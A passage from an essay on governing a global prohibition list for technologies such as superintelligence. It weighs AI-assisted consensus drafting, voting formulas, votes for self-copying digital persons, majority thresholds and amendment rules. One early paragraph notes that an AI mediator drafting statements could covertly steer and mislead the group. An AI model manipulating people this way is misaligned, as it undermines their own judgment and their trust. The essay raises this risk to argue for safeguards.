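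A 56% preference is a modest lead, and the system's ability to serve thousands of groups at once is more important. For a prohibition list, though, the designers would have to change how it selects a statement. It picks the one that does best in an election, so a draft that most members love could win even if one member finds it monstrous. Drafters looking for an overlapping consensus would want the draft whose strongest opponent objects least.

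*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground Between Israeli and Palestinian Peacebuilders* (2025) describes a later test among people with much more to disagree about. Between April and July 2024, Andrew Konya and colleagues used language models and several rounds of online dialogue with about 138 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, including people from Gaza. The process produced joint statements, including demands to world leaders, that at least 84% of participants on each side supported. That much agreement is remarkable during a war, even though all the participants already worked for peace.

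Neither test involved a mediator with an interest in the outcome. An AI that drafts a group's statement can also steer the group towards a particular outcome, and people are bad at noticing when an AI misleads them. Groups could reduce this risk by using several systems from rival developers and publishing every draft.

### Who votes

If each state had one vote, Tuvalu's 10,000 people would count for as much as India's 1.4 billion, and states with less than a tenth of the world's population could form a two-thirds majority. If people voted directly, India and China together would have about 35% of the votes, enough to block any ban that needed a three-quarters majority. Direct voting would also require secret ballots in countries whose governments do not hold free elections.

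A double majority would require the approval of most states and of states representing most of the world's population. The EU's Council already passes most laws this way, with the support of 55% of member states representing 65% of the population. The rule keeps small and large states from outvoting each other. But neither count measures agreement between worldviews. Baha'is and Jehovah's Witnesses live in many countries but govern none, so their position could get no votes in either count, and even governments that persecute them would vote on their behalf.

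Great powers have an advantage under any formula, because a ban on building superintelligence would achieve little if the states able to build it stayed out. The co-chair in Geneva hoped for a "San Francisco moment" for AI, referring to the 1945 conference that founded the UN. Smaller states there objected to giving five powers a veto in the Security Council. They accepted it after the American senator Tom Connally tore up a copy of the Charter in front of them and said that if they defeated the veto, they would also have to report at home that they had torn up the Charter.

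A treaty can also give too many states the power to block it. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and in 2025 it still lacked ratifications from nine of them, including the United States, Russia and China. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the two leading AI powers as moving apart, so a list that needs both may wait a long time to take effect, though a list without either would probably fail.

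### People who do not exist yet

Most of the people who would live under a lasting list have not been born and cannot vote on it, so somebody has to speak for them. Since 2016, Wales has had a commissioner for future generations who can investigate and advise public bodies but cannot overrule them. In 2015, the Japanese town of Yahaba asked some residents to discuss local policy as if they lived in 2060, and gave them ceremonial robes to help them imagine it. These residents tended to favour more ambitious long-term plans than those who spoke for the present.

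The experiment suggests that people can take a longer view when asked, but it gives them no information about what their descendants will value. A Catholic delegate for the future might picture human families, while a utilitarian might picture trillions of digital persons, and each would vote accordingly. These delegates could agree more easily on protecting future people's ability to choose, which would make them suspicious of both irreversible acts and bans that nobody can repeal.

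Digital persons create a different problem, because one of them could become a majority by copying itself. If a single digital voter copied itself once a day, and every copy did the same, there would be more than eight billion of them after 33 days. A ratification procedure could not let each copy vote immediately, even if everyone agreed that all the copies were persons.

One answer is to give each original digital person a single vote and divide it among the copies. That works while the copies are nearly identical, but after 20 years of separate lives, a thousand copies might hold very different views, and each would still have only a thousandth of a vote. A waiting period before new copies could vote would slow the growth in voters, but an owner could prepare copies years in advance. Voters could also fix digital persons' combined share of the vote, say at a quarter, however many there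 were. This would protect humans from being outvoted, but if digital persons later made up nearly all of the population, they could reasonably call it discrimination.

Voters also need to be independent. A company that can train its digital workers to share its aims would in effect cast their votes, so it would be unwise to give votes to minds that somebody else can edit. The first list will probably come into force before any state recognises digital persons. But if only humans can amend it, digital persons would depend on humans to give up power voluntarily. The drafters could at least require a regular review of who may vote.

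### How large a majority

*The Calculus of Consent* (1962), by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, treats the choice of how large a majority to require as a trade-off between the harm people can expect from decisions made against their will and the effort of reaching agreement. Requiring a larger majority reduces the expected harm, which reaches zero under unanimity because anyone can refuse. It also increases the effort, most steeply near unanimity, when each remaining voter can hold out for a special favour. The best rule minimises the sum of the two, so people should want a larger majority for decisions that could hurt them badly.

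Making a ban global increases the harm from both a bad ban and a delayed one. Nobody can emigrate to escape a global ban, which is a reason to require near-unanimous approval. But reaching that level of agreement takes longer, and engineered plagues could kill millions before a ban on them is ratified.

The table shows the chance that a ban passes when 20 blocs vote and each independently accepts it with the same probability.

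| Chance that each bloc accepts | All 20 must accept | At least 15 must accept | At least 11 must accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 99.97% | Almost 100% |
| 70% | 0.08% | 42% | 95% |
| 50% | About one in a million | 2% | 41% |

A unanimity rule would probably block even a ban that nearly everyone wants. A three-quarters rule would almost always pass that ban, but it would also pass some contested ones. If each bloc had a 70% chance of supporting a ban, it would pass about two times in five, and up to five blocs would then be bound by a ban they had rejected.

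Real blocs do not decide independently, because they have allies, share religions and react to the same disasters. Suppose six of the 20 always follow one great power, which accepts with a probability of 95%, and the other 14 decide alone. The chance of unanimity rises from 36% to 46%, because it depends on fewer separate decisions. The chance of success under the three-quarters rule falls from 99.97% to about 95%, because a refusal by the great power now removes six votes. If all 20 voted together, both rules would succeed 95% of the time. Persuading the leader of an alliance may therefore matter more than the voting rule.

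Buchanan and Tullock's argument for large majorities also depends on whether people fear being overruled more than being blocked. The political scientist Douglas Rae pointed out in 1969 that someone who dislikes both equally should prefer a simple majority. On a contested ban, the permissive side mainly fears being overruled and the restrictive side mainly fears being blocked. Requiring more than a simple majority therefore favours the permissive side, though that may be justified for bans that nobody can escape.

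### Voting on bans singly or together

If the blocs vote on each ban separately, each one passes or fails on its own. If ten bans each had an independent 36% chance of unanimous support, three or four would pass on average. A package that required every bloc to accept all ten would pass about once in 28,000 attempts.

Voting on bans as a package can also pass some that would fail separately, because voters can trade support for one ban for support for another. Suppose this table shows what three blocs would gain or lose from two bans.

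| Bloc | Ban X | Ban Y | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +5 | −2 | +3 |
| B | −2 | +5 | +3 |
| C | −4 | −4 | −8 |

Suppose A and B each want a different global ban and oppose the other's, but both would gain if the two bans passed together. If they were the only voters and each had a veto, both bans would fail in separate votes but could pass as a package. Buchanan and Tullock defend such vote trading because it lets people give way on what matters little to them and win on what matters a lot. If a third voter, C, opposed both bans and a simple majority decided, each ban alone would lose two to one, but the package would pass two to one, even though C would lose more than A and B together would gain.

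Trading is therefore much safer under unanimity, where C could refuse or demand something in return. But unanimity also lets a bloc block a popular ban unless a contested one passes too, as happened in the cloning talks. A compromise could be to vote on each ban separately and let blocs make their acceptance conditional. For example, A could accept Y on condition that X also passed. The conditions would be public, and a ban that every bloc accepted unconditionally would take effect without waiting for the rest.

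### Consent under threat of catastrophe

People might ratify a list because they are terrified of the alternative. Their consent can still count, just as a patient who agrees to surgery to avoid dying has still agreed, but it matters where the danger comes from. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if one side obtained it by an unlawful threat of force. A warning about a plague that some third party might release is not such a threat. If a government races towards superintelligence and then offers its own list as the only protection from that race, its offer is much closer to coercion.

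The law of rescue at sea covers a case between these two. The captain of a sinking ship will promise almost anything to a tug that arrives in time. The 1989 International Convention on Salvage lets a court annul or change a contract made under the influence of danger if its terms are unfair. The captain's agreement still counts, so the rescuer can expect fair payment but cannot hold the captain to extortionate terms.

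Consent to a prohibition list in an emergency could work in the same way. It would justify bans that address the emergency, for as long as it lasts, but not unrelated clauses that the proposer had added because nobody dared to refuse. Once the danger had passed, voters would have to approve the list again. No court stands above a global enforcer, so its makers would have to build this second vote into it from the start.

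### How to amend the list

The amendment rule determines how long a mistake in the list lasts. The night watchman's rule would let any major power keep a mistake in place. Under a three-quarters rule, the outcome depends on whether the blocs must vote to repeal a ban or to renew it. If repeal requires 15 of 20 blocs, six can keep the ban in force against the wishes of the other 14, whereas if renewal requires 15, six can end it.

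In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson argued that the earth belongs to the living, and calculated from mortality tables that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years. Letting a ban on engineered plagues expire would be reckless, because one failed vote to renew it could legalise them. Expiry is more attractive for contested bans, since each generation would have to consent to them again.

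A renewal vote also gives leverage to states that would otherwise have none. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, and states without nuclear weapons obtained promises of disarmament in return. Those states have since complained that the nuclear powers did not keep the promises, but they can no longer threaten to let the treaty expire, as they could have in 2020 if it had been extended for only another 25 years.

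New dangers may require additions faster than 190 parliaments can ratify them. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, has a tested method for faster changes. Its members can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. The change then binds all members, including those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. A global list of bans could similarly let member states update the technical definition of a banned pathogen by a quick vote, but require a much larger majority to add a new kind of ban.

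Dryzek and colleagues suggest reconvening their assembly periodically, with different members, to reconsider its principles as the science changes. Such an assembly could review each ban before its renewal vote. Its members would know how the ban had worked in practice, which nobody could have known at the first ratification. The enforcer should not help choose or brief the members, because they would be reviewing its work.
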